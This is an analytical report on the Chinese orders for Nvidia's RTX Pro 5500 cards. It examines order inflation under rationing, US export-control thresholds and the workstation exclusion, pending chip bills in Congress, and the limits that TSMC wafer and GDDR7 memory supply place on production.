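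Permission to buy may still come with conditions. After Washington cleared sales of the more powerful H200 earlier in 2026, ByteDance and Tencent were told to keep their first shipments in Hong Kong rather than mainland China, according to an August report cited by ChinaTechNews. Similar conditions on the RTX Pro 5500 could reduce how many cards companies take, even if Nvidia can supply them.

### How rationing inflates orders

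Supply chain researchers have long known that shortages make orders misleading. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, explained why. When a manufacturer cannot fill every order, it often gives each customer the same percentage of what that customer asked for. This proportional rationing rewards customers who exaggerate their orders.

A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10% of its order should ask for 1 million. If it asked for only 100,000, it would expect to get 10,000. In general, a buyer should divide the number it needs by the share it expects to receive.

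But other buyers can do the same calculation. Suppose ten companies each need 100,000 cards and the manufacturer has 500,000 to divide in proportion to their orders.

| What the companies ask for | Total ordered | Fill rate | First company receives | Each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each asks for 100,000 | 1 million | 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The first asks for 200,000, the others for 100,000 | 1.1 million | 45% | About 91,000 | About 45,000 |
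| Each asks for 200,000 | 2 million | 25% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The first company gains by doubling its order, and each of the others loses a little. When they double theirs as well, each company is back to 50,000 cards. The shortage now looks twice as bad, although nobody needs more cards than before and the manufacturer is making the same number. Each company then has a reason to double its order again.

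*Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), by Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere, showed that many ways of dividing scarce goods lead buyers to ask for more than they want, while others give buyers no reason to exaggerate. One such method divides the goods equally, except that no buyer gets more than it asked for. In the example above, each company would receive 50,000 cards whether it asked for 100,000 or 10 million.

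Equal shares would be awkward for Nvidia, however, because Tansun would have the same claim as ByteDance until its order was filled. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang recommend dividing the goods according to customers' past purchases instead. The RTX Pro 5500 has no past sales because it is new, but Nvidia could use customers' purchases of other products. If buyers believe Nvidia is using either method, they have much less reason to exaggerate their orders.

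Exaggerating an order is also risky when the seller can hold the buyer to it. The company that asked for 1 million cards in the hope of getting 100,000 would have to pay $11.4 billion if the manufacturer delivered them all. Buyers are therefore more likely to over-order when they can withdraw a request freely than when they would lose a deposit or pay a cancellation penalty.

Orders can collapse when a shortage ends. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how mobile phone distributors ordered far too many handsets from Motorola in late 1994 because they remembered shortages at the previous two Christmases. Motorola reported record earnings for the quarter, but its share price fell almost 10% when investors realized the distributors had more phones than they could sell.

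### Are the Chinese orders inflated?

The best evidence that the orders are inflated is their growth since October. Buyers reportedly added about 4 million cards in the six weeks after Nvidia's warning that it could fill only 5% to 10% of orders became public. A warning like that would normally send buyers looking for another product, but when supply is rationed in proportion to orders, it gives them a reason to order more of the same one.

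Some of the increase could still be real. New customers may have joined, as Yoozoo apparently did, and others may have waited until they were more confident of Beijing's approval.

Buyers may also order extra cards to resell. Anyone who bought an RTX Pro 6000D in 2025 could reportedly sell it for twice the price a year later. A trader who expects the same of the RTX Pro 5500 could profit from ordering as many as possible, even with no use for them. Listed companies have another incentive, because investors may reward them for announcing an order, as Tansun's did. Neither motive has been proven in this case.

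On the other hand, the largest buyers can clearly use the cards for inference, and they cannot freely buy better Nvidia chips. Tansun and Yoozoo have also signed contracts that penalize them for refusing delivery. If either company had greatly exaggerated its needs, a sudden increase in supply could leave it with bills it cannot pay.

The simple theory also cannot explain the whole order. If every company had needed exactly 10% of what it asked for, real demand would have been 600,000 cards. Nvidia's warning to its partners implied a supply of 300,000 to 600,000, so at the top of that range there would be no real shortage. That is hard to reconcile with the high price of the old card and the companies' efforts to find other chips.

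The timing suggests that the companies exaggerated less in their first orders. Nvidia issued its warning in response to the requests, so the companies could not have based their original numbers on it. As the September deadline approached, the supply figure in the press was The Information's 500,000 cards a quarter, or 2 million a year. A company that expected to get half of its order based on that figure would have asked for twice what it needed. If all of them had done so, the 6 million cards requested would represent a real demand of about 3 million.

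That number is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows what they expected. But it suggests the first 6 million cards are better evidence of demand than the 4 million buyers added later, when they knew how severe the rationing might be.

### Could the buyers power and pay for the cards?

Power demand is one way to check whether 6 million cards is plausible. At their maximum of 600 watts each, the cards would draw 3.6 gigawatts, about as much as three or four large nuclear reactors produce. Cooling and the computers that house the cards would probably raise the total to between 5 and 6 gigawatts.

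Running the cards alone at full power for a year would use about 32 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is about a third of the roughly 100 terawatt-hours that all Chinese data centers used in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures, but only about 0.3% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China uses each year.

Installing the cards would be harder than generating the power for them. With eight cards in each machine, the buyers would need 750,000 machines, plus buildings, transformers and cooling equipment. They could not install all of that in a few months. But even if China received all of Nvidia's reported maximum of 3 million cards a year, they would add only 1.8 gigawatts of demand a year before cooling. So the order is physically possible if the companies wanted the cards over several years, and the first 60,000 would need only 36 megawatts.

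Money is a tighter limit. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan for 2026. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Tencent spent about 77 billion yuan in 2024. These total about 364 billion yuan a year, or $54 billion at the exchange rate of October 2026.

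The three companies' share of the October order, more than $35 billion, would take up about two-thirds of that. Those budgets must also pay for buildings, networks and other chips, including Chinese-made ones and the accelerators needed for training. The spending figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, and budgets may have risen a good deal since. Even so, it would be surprising if the companies intended to spend so much in one year on a card that is badly suited to training.

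ByteDance's chip budget raises the same doubt. It had reportedly set aside about 85 billion of its 160 billion yuan for AI processors, enough for about 1.1 million RTX Pro 5500 cards if it bought nothing else. If it ordered about 1 million, the average for the three companies, it would spend nearly a whole year's chip budget.

But the companies can easily afford what they expect to receive. If Nvidia fills 10% of the order, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent will owe about $3.5 billion between them, or 6% to 7% of that annual spending. They probably never expected to pay for all the cards, which would help explain why they asked for more than their budgets seem to allow.

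The other half of the order is harder to explain. Companies other than the three giants must have ordered about 3 million cards, worth some $34 billion. Only Tansun and Yoozoo have disclosed such purchases in detail, and their contracts average about 32,000 cards. More than 90 companies would have to place orders of that size to reach 3 million, although a few large cloud companies could account for much of the total.

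Some of this half may also be demand counted twice. 第一财经 describes Tansun's rental business as serving leading internet companies and developers of general-purpose AI models. If ByteDance asks Nvidia for 100,000 cards, and a rental company asks for another 100,000 hoping to rent them to ByteDance, the order grows by 200,000 even though ByteDance needs only 100,000.

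## What "export-compliant" means under US rules

"Export-compliant" means that Nvidia can ship the RTX Pro 5500 to China without a US licence, so no US official has to approve the sale. This is partly why Chinese companies could ask for millions of the cards. Nvidia itself decides whether it needs a licence by comparing the card with the Commerce Department's limits, but the department can later disagree.

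Outsiders can't fully check Nvidia's decision on this card because the published specifications include its memory bandwidth but not its AI throughput. The bandwidth is just below one US limit. The throughput is probably below another, but that may be enough only if the card counts as a workstation product rather than a data-center product.

### Total processing performance

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list of goods that need an export licence. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and a chip that meets its criteria generally needs a licence to go to China. The main criteria date from October 2023, when the department rewrote the entry as two simplified paragraphs, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

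The first test is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The highest limit in the entry is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches that limit if it performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Chips usually work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so different number formats tend to give the same TPP. If they don't, the highest result counts, which stops a manufacturer from lowering its score by choosing a convenient format.

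According to a footnote in the RTX Pro 5000 data sheet (Nvidia, 2026), the advertised AI performance figure is for 4-bit numbers "with sparsity", a shortcut for models in which half of the parameters in each small group are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, which doubles the advertised speed. The export rules count the speed without this shortcut, so the advertised figure has to be halved.

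The table applies this to the RTX 5090 and the RTX 5090 D, a version that Nvidia introduced for China in January 2025.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised operations per second, in trillions | 3,352 | 2,375 |
| Without sparsity (divided by 2) | 1,676 | 1,187.5 |
| TPP (multiplied by 4 bits) | 6,704 | 4,750 |
| Compared with the limit of 4,800 | 40% above | 1% below |

The two cards have the same number of cores. Nvidia slowed the Chinese version's AI calculations by 29% and left the rest of the card almost unchanged, so it runs games about as well as the original. The core count is therefore a poor way to tell whether a card is below the limit.

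### The RTX Pro 5500's missing figure

The RTX Pro 5500 has as many cores as both of them, but its TPP is unknown. Summaries of Nvidia's product page by Lilly and 中华网 list the card's memory, bandwidth and power draw, but not its operations per second.

If Nvidia let the card run AI calculations as fast as the RTX 5090, its TPP would be about 6,700, which is over the limit. If Nvidia slowed it as much as the RTX 5090 D, its TPP would be about 4,750, which is under it. Tom's Hardware expected performance comparable to the RTX 5090's because the two cards share a processor and a core count. But the card could match the RTX 5090 in graphics and still be slower at AI, as the RTX 5090 D was.

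Nvidia has very probably slowed the card, though the public figures don't prove it. It has been taking orders openly from the largest companies in China, and anyone with a sample could measure the card's speed in an afternoon. Shipping millions of cards that were 40% over a well-known limit would be a reckless violation of the law. Once Nvidia publishes the card's advertised speed, it will be easy to compare with the limit, because a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 2,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity.

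If a card above 4,800 is not meant for data centers, the seller can also notify the bureau in advance and ship it under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, unless the bureau objects. None of the reports on the RTX Pro 5500 mentions such a notification, and Nvidia has preferred to make slower versions of its gaming cards for China.

### Performance density and the workstation exclusion

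A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, because a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and connect them on a circuit board. The entry therefore has a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A small chip with a high TPP can need a license even if a larger one with the same TPP does not.

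The density limits do not apply to chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centers, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. This exclusion keeps ordinary gaming and workstation cards out of the licensing system.

| TPP | Performance density | Data-center product | Other product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Licence, or advance notification |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more | Licence | No licence |
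| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more | Licence | No licence |
| Below 1,600 | Any | No licence | No licence |

The GB202 chip in the RTX Pro 5500 is about 750 square millimeters. With a TPP of 4,750, its density would be 6.3, above the limit of 1.6. Nvidia would need a licence to sell such a card to China as a data-center product, but not as a workstation card.

To sell the same chip to Chinese data centers without a licence, Nvidia would have to keep its TPP below 2,400, where the density falls below 3.2. Nvidia can therefore double the card's TPP by labeling it a workstation product.

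The card's real TPP is unknown, but it is more likely to be between 2,400 and 4,800 than below 2,400. In that range, the card is export-compliant only because it is a workstation card. Nvidia could have slowed it to below 2,400, where the label would not matter, but it has little reason to give up half of the permitted performance if it trusts the exclusion.

### The memory bandwidth limit

TPP and density don't measure memory bandwidth, which is important for inference. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese data centers, performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400. Its density is about 2.9. But Nvidia gave it fast HBM with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second, which made it much more useful for inference than you'd expect from its TPP.

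In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

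Three months later, the government reversed its policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The government agreed to grant licences, but the licence requirement remained, so it still matters for a card introduced in September 2026.

Press reports usually put the bandwidth limit at 1.4 terabytes (1,400 GB) per second, but Nvidia's filing does not contain this number. Read literally, "the H20's memory bandwidth" would mean 4,000 GB per second, far above the RTX Pro 5500's. The government sent the requirement to companies in letters it has not published.

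The number appears to come from one of those letters. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on an email in which Intel told Chinese customers which of its chips would need a licence. The limits were 1,400 GB per second for memory, 1,100 for connections to other chips and 1,700 for the two together. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill, contains the same three numbers, as does a June 2026 amendment by Representative Brian Mast, which the House Rules Committee posted. The bill's drafters are unlikely to have arrived at the same three numbers by chance, although the bill does not prove what the earlier letter required.

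Nvidia's products since then also fit the reported limit. The RTX 5090 D had a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. In August 2025 Nvidia introduced a second version with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344. Reuters reported that month that the RTX Pro 6000D, the earlier card made only for China, had a bandwidth of 1,398, the same as the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia would have had little reason to slow the memory of all three cards to just below 1,400 if the real limit were 4,000.

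This probably explains why Nvidia runs the RTX Pro 5500's memory more slowly than the RTX 5090's. The card would be over the limit at the RTX 5090's speed, but at 1,398 it is 0.14% below. Its PCI Express connection adds 128, for a total of 1,526, which is below 1,700.

Nvidia slowed the memory of a gaming card too, so it apparently assumes the bandwidth limit applies to products outside data centers. If so, the workstation label helps the RTX Pro 5500 with only the density test.

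### A workstation card in a server rack

The exclusion raises a problem because Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 5500 as a workstation card, but the companies that ordered millions of them want them for inference and will probably mount about eight in each server. It is hard to see what else they could do with so many, since ByteDance, for example, employs fewer than a million engineers who need a powerful workstation.

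This is arguably a gap in the rules. The exclusion was useful for controlling AI accelerators without requiring licences for game consoles and design software, but it makes less sense for a card that goes into a data center. Nvidia's choice of label can double the chip's permitted performance without changing the calculations it performs.

Nvidia's own products show how small the distinction can be. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 6000, which uses the same chip, both as a "data center GPU" called the Server Edition and as a desktop card called the Workstation Edition. It also advertises the rack-mountable RTX Pro 5500 for running AI agents, which seems much like data center work.

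The limits also apply to each chip separately, so they do not restrict the total processing performance a buyer can acquire. An H200 needs a licence, but about three and a third cards with a TPP of 4,750 match its processing performance, so a buyer who can't get an H200 can legally buy four of those cards instead.

Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. They write about US policy in general, but the RTX Pro 5500 would be a reasonable example.

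The opposing argument is that the rules work as written. The exclusion depends on how the seller designs and markets a product, which Nvidia knows before shipping it. A test based on how buyers use the card would be much harder to apply, because the same card can be in a film studio one year and in a rented server the next.

The government also foresaw that people would use strong graphics cards for AI, which is presumably why it kept the limit of 4,800 for products outside data centers instead of exempting them. It then added a bandwidth limit, and Nvidia slowed its cards to meet it. The RTX Pro 5500 is still poorly suited to training large models, so the controls are working roughly as intended if their main aim is to slow Chinese training.

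Another rule does depend on how buyers use chips. A company needs a licence to send even ordinary chips to China if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are for a supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, which is enough room for about 400 big racks. An RTX 5090 performs about 105 trillion such operations per second. If the RTX Pro 5500 does about the same, about 1,900 cards in that space would reach the limit, and they would fit in fewer than 240 eight-card servers.

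It is unclear whether such a hall would count as a supercomputer. The rule covers a single computing system, and cards that each process separate requests are arguably thousands of small computers in one room. But ByteDance and the others could reach the physical threshold with a tiny fraction of what they ordered, and the press has reported widely on why they want the cards, so Nvidia would have difficulty claiming it didn't know. The rule gives the government a way to stop large installations without rewriting entry 3A090.

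The text of the rules better supports the argument that the card complies. Nvidia has sold cut-down gaming cards to China on the same basis since the RTX 4090 D in December 2023, and said at the time that it had consulted the US government extensively about that card. But if the government wants to limit inference as well as training, the purpose of the rules better supports the argument that there is a gap. Nvidia's marketing is the weakest point in its position, because a rack-mounted workstation is much closer to a server than a gaming PC is.

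### What the Commerce Department has said

The Commerce Department does not appear to have said publicly whether Nvidia may ship the RTX Pro 5500 to China. Tom's Hardware called the card "export-compliant" in October and "export-friendly" in a November headline, but these journalists' descriptions are not evidence of a government decision.

The department's silence is normal, because companies usually classify their own products. They can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling, but the bureau does not publish its answers. In January 2025 the bureau also gave chip factories more detailed instructions for confirming that a design is below the limits, so TSMC has its own reasons to check.

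The closest precedent is the very similar RTX Pro 6000D, which the US government let Nvidia sell. That is fairly good evidence that the government would allow the RTX Pro 5500, though a few thousand cards attract less attention than 6 million. The government can also change its mind quickly. It stopped H20 sales with a letter, without publishing a new rule or waiting for Congress.

### How the B300 and H200 differ

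The B300 and H200 are both far above the TPP limit, so Nvidia needs a licence to sell either one to China. Officials consider each H200 application on its merits, but they start from a presumption of refusal for the B300, which in practice is a ban.

Until January 2026 the H200 faced the same presumption as the B300. That month the Commerce Department published a rule, often called the H200 rule, that set two limits for case-by-case review.

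| | Limit for case-by-case review | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,832 | More than 50,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | Below 6,500 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |

The H200's TPP is calculated from its 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The department evidently set the limits to include the H200 and exclude Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators.

To get an H200 licence, Nvidia must show that American customers can get enough H200s and that making chips for China will not use factory capacity needed for US orders. Its shipments to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to US customers, measured in total TPP. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The government also collects a 25% duty when the chips pass through the United States.

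A licence application for chips like the H200 must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces them. The bureau then generally limits the licence to the quantity in that order. A buyer can make the order conditional on the licence, but it still has to state a quantity in a document that Nvidia gives to the US government. The RTX Pro 5500 doesn't need a licence, so buyers can ask Nvidia for any quantity they like, which makes it easier for them to exaggerate their orders.

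Nvidia can also divide the RTX Pro 5500 among countries as it wishes. If the H200's conditions applied, it would have to ship at least two cards to US customers for every one it shipped to China. With the reported maximum of 3 million cards in 2027, China could receive at most 1 million, or about 17% of the order reported in November. Nvidia would probably also fail to meet the condition on American supply, since it can't make enough cards for its existing customers.

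Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting.

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them by renting computers in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved against this with an interim rule on foreign actors' use of advanced computing based on American technology. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). If renting B300s abroad becomes harder, a weaker card that companies can install in China becomes more attractive.

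### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing tighter chip controls, but none had become law. Lawmakers planned to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers often use it to pass proposals that might fail on their own.

The three bills are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. By mid-July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three, and senators planned to include them in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks, the AI OVERWATCH Act's main sponsor. Within days, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs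 as threat to global supply chains*).

The bills gained support after a political scandal in November that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign briefly. By the end of the month, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), members of both parties were calling for tighter limits and federal investigators were examining whether chips had reached China illegally. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Huang answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

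Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, seems to have been the last obstacle among congressional leaders. Faisal describes him as the final lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Scott signaled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress was expected to release the full text of the defense bill within days, after which both chambers would have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

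Only one of the three bills could plausibly stop sales of the RTX Pro 5500.

| Bill | Main effect | Would it reach the RTX Pro 5500? |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Requires licences for advanced chips by law and bars the strongest ones from China | Probably not in its April version; the final version could |
| Chip Security Act | Requires exporters to track the location of advanced chips | Probably not, if it covers only chips under entry 3A090 |
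| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | No |

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, applied to products under entry 3A090 and closely related entries, so a card outside those entries would not need tracking. Representative Bill Huizenga's version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with a government assessment of which tracking methods are feasible, so even covered products would not need tracking immediately.

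### Would the AI OVERWATCH Act stop the card?

The April version of the bill would cover any chip above the existing TPP and density limits, and any chip above the three bandwidth limits. It would put the 1,400 GB limit in a public statute. In a July press release, Senator Jim Banks (2026) described the bill as codifying the controls in the H200 rule.

But the bill excludes products that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This exclusion is broader than the one in the current rules because it has no upper limit on TPP. Even an RTX 5090 would fall outside the bill, although the existing rules would still apply to it. If the Commerce Department accepts that the RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, the April version of the bill would not affect it.

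If the department instead decided that it was a data-center card, it could fall into the U.S. Senate bill's stricter category of "restricted" chips, for which the department would have to refuse every licence for China. This category includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds the older TPP and density limits. Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500 in September 2026, and given the GB202's die area, a TPP of 2,400 or more would exceed those limits.

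Nvidia could reply that the bill refers to when a chip was first marketed, and that it has sold the GB202 in the RTX 5090 since January 2025. On that reading, the card would be in the milder category. The department could eventually grant licences for it, but only after sending Congress a national AI strategy. It would also have to certify for each licence that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American buyers, which would be difficult for a card that Nvidia cannot make in sufficient numbers.

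An older proposal, the GAIN AI Act, focused mainly on American supply. Its text, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2025), would have restricted exports of even less advanced AI chips to China while US buyers were still waiting for the same products. Congress dropped it from the previous year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. Depending on how it defined those chips, it could have threatened the RTX Pro 5500 order more than the April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, because the shortage itself would have been a reason to stop the exports.

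The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defense bill may differ from the April one. According to Faisal, it would bar sales of "Blackwell-calibre" chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The April version has no 18-month limit. The RTX Pro 5500 is a Blackwell product by name, but its memory bandwidth is less than a fifth of the B300's. Nvidia can keep selling the card if the final text defines the banned chips by performance and keeps the workstation exclusion, but not if it bans the whole Blackwell generation or drops the exclusion.

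The definition matters because nearly the whole order would still be undelivered if an 18-month ban began in January 2027. Such a ban would last until July 2028. Buyers knew about the bills before the card appeared, which gave them another reason to order early.

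## Why Nvidia is not making more

TSMC could probably make enough processors for the whole Chinese order. Even 6 million RTX Pro 5500 cards would need only about 4% to 5% of a year's output on the manufacturing process involved. Memory is harder to get because each card needs 84 GB and there is a worldwide shortage. The deliveries up to March 2027 are tiny simply because the orders came in late September and new chips take months to make.

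A shortage can be a physical limit, where factories could not make more cards at any price, or an allocation choice, where Nvidia or one of its suppliers prefers to use the capacity for something else. Which one it is depends on the period. Over four months almost everything is fixed, but over two years Nvidia is rich enough to outbid others for most of what it needs.

### Why the first deliveries are so small

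TSMC makes processors on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each finished wafer into separate chips. A chip as complex as the GB202, the RTX Pro 5500's processor, typically spends three to four months in the factory. Testing it, packaging it and mounting it on a board take several more weeks.

If Nvidia had ordered extra wafers on 1 October, the day after the Chinese companies' reported deadline, the finished cards would have arrived in about February or March 2027. Bloomberg's sources expected the first large batch around February, so the early deliveries probably reflect what Nvidia had planned before it knew how many cards China wanted.

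A shortage of processors or memory cannot explain a figure as low as 60,000 cards. That many cards need fewer than 1,100 wafers, which TSMC can process in about four hours on its lines for this type of chip. The cards need about as much memory as 160,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards.

Nvidia could have made RTX Pro 5500 cards faster by using processors meant for the RTX 5090, a gaming card with the same chip. It would still have needed the right memory chips and enough assembly capacity, and it may not have wanted to rush a card that customers had not yet tested. If Nvidia had many of these processors in stock, the early shortage is partly a choice, but Nvidia does not publish how many it had.

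### How many wafers the order needs

The GB202 covers about 750 square millimeters, and a standard wafer is 300 millimeters across. Dividing the wafer's area by the chip's gives 94 chips, but rectangular chips do not fit along a round edge. A common formula subtracts the loss:

π × 150² / 750 − π × 300 / √(2 × 750) ≈ 94 − 24 = 70 chips

At an assumed rate of one defect per 10 square centimeters, slightly fewer than half of the 70 chips on a wafer would have no defects. Nvidia can still use most of the others, because it can switch off damaged processor blocks and the RTX Pro 5500 needs only 170 of the chip's 192. If 80% of the chips are usable, a wafer supplies 56 cards.

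TSMC does not publish its capacity for each process, but its revenue gives a rough idea. The GB202 uses a 4-nanometer process, which TSMC counts as part of its 5-nanometer family. (These names label generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives TSMC's quarterly revenue as $40.2 billion and the 5-nanometer family's share of wafer revenue as 33%, which is at most $13.3 billion. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, that would be about 660,000 wafers a quarter, or 2.7 million a year.

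The true number is probably between 2 million and 3 million. TSMC keeps its wafer prices secret, and part of its revenue comes from services such as packaging.

| Cards | Wafers if every chip works | Wafers if 80% work | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (one buyer's projection to the end of 2027) | 10,000 | 12,500 | About 0.5% |
| 3 million (Nvidia's reported maximum for 2027) | 43,000 | 54,000 | 2% to 3% |
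| 6 million (the November order) | 86,000 | 107,000 | 4% to 5% |
| 10 million (the December order) | 143,000 | 179,000 | 6% to 9% |

These shares understate the difficulty for Nvidia because it competes with other TSMC customers for the same lines. If Nvidia had a third of the capacity, the November order would take 11% to 16% of that third. Filling the order would be quite possible, but Nvidia would have to give up many other products.

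Nvidia aimed to ship about 2 million of an earlier card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, between its planned release in the third quarter of 2025 and the end of that year, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new China-specific RTX 6000D rumored, expected to ship 2 million units*. That is a faster rate than the 3 million cards Nvidia could reportedly make in all of 2027. TSMC was to make the 6000D on the same 4-nanometer process.

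The precedent is weak, because TweakTown got the figure from a post on X relaying the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, and Nvidia never carried out the plan. Still, the precedent makes it harder to believe that 3 million is the most TSMC could produce. The limit more likely reflects how much capacity Nvidia reserved, or how much memory it expected to get.

### Rubin uses a different process

Two of the people who spoke to Reuters expected Nvidia to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin from 2027. This is the only explanation for the shortage from people reported to know about the orders. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* gives the share as "most", but Stan and 권 both describe it as a large part, which could be less than half.

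The explanation is incomplete. Nvidia makes Rubin's main processors on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so producing them does not directly take wafers from the RTX Pro 5500. Rubin also began competing for capacity before 2027, since Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that it was ramping the platform into full production.

Rubin can still reduce the supply of 4-nanometer chips, because the 3-nanometer and 4-nanometer processes share much of their equipment. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the company was converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips. These conversions leave less capacity for the GB202.

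Until new factories open, converting older lines is one of the few quick ways for TSMC to make more Rubin chips. Customers had booked all of its 3-nanometer capacity through 2026–2027, according to TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026), and a new factory takes two to three years to build. Techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported that the next one in Taiwan should begin volume production in the first half of 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 for a factory in Arizona and 2028 for one in Japan.

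TSMC does not seem to have lost much 5-nanometer capacity this way so far, though the amount is unknown. In the second quarter of 2025, the 5-nanometer family brought in 36% of wafer revenue, when total revenue was about $30 billion. Its share has since fallen to 33%, but total revenue has grown so much that 5-nanometer revenue is up by more than a fifth. Higher prices may account for some of that increase, but output probably has not collapsed.

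Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators compete more directly for the capacity. The B300 uses a version of the same 4-nanometer process, and each one contains two processor chips slightly larger than the GB202. AI companies outside China are still buying B300s. If Nvidia is short of 4-nanometer wafers, the B300 is a more likely cause than Rubin, although Reuters' sources reportedly mentioned only Rubin.

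### The memory problem

Six million cards with 84 GB each would need 504 million GB of GDDR7, or 168 million memory chips of 3 GB. Three million cards would need half as much.

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped worldwide in 2024. If they averaged 12 GB each, they used about 420 million GB of memory. The Chinese order would need more graphics memory than all of those cards combined, but only a small share of TSMC's wafers. This is the best reason to think that the supply of memory limits production of the card more than the supply of processors does.

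Memory was already scarce when Nvidia introduced the card. GDDR7 and HBM are both kinds of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer, and the same few companies make nearly all of it. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes shortages across several industries to AI companies' demand for HBM. According to the American manufacturer Micron, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary computer memory, so a manufacturer gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each extra gigabyte of HBM it makes.

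Prices show how severe the shortage is. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found that the average price of a 32 GB set of current desktop memory had risen 363% in a year. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reports that graphics cards have become much more expensive for the same reason.

Memory manufacturers don't expect the shortage to ease soon. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the South Korean company SK Hynix, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Samsung warned that it could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*). Both companies profit from high prices and have some interest in making customers nervous, but the prices support their warnings.

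Those forecasts are about memory in general. The clearest evidence on GDDR7 comes from PC Partner, a Hong Kong graphics card maker, which warned in August that shortages of cheaper cards would get worse. TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) names the supply of GDDR6 and GDDR7 as the main problem.

Closely related cards drew supply warnings in 2025, before the shortage became this bad. The research firm TrendForce said tight supplies of GDDR7 could limit production of the RTX Pro 6000, and Samsung was then Nvidia's only supplier of that memory, according to I-Connect007's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Shipments Expected to Rise Amid Market Uncertainties*. Tom's Hardware reported a similar concern about Nvidia's card for China.

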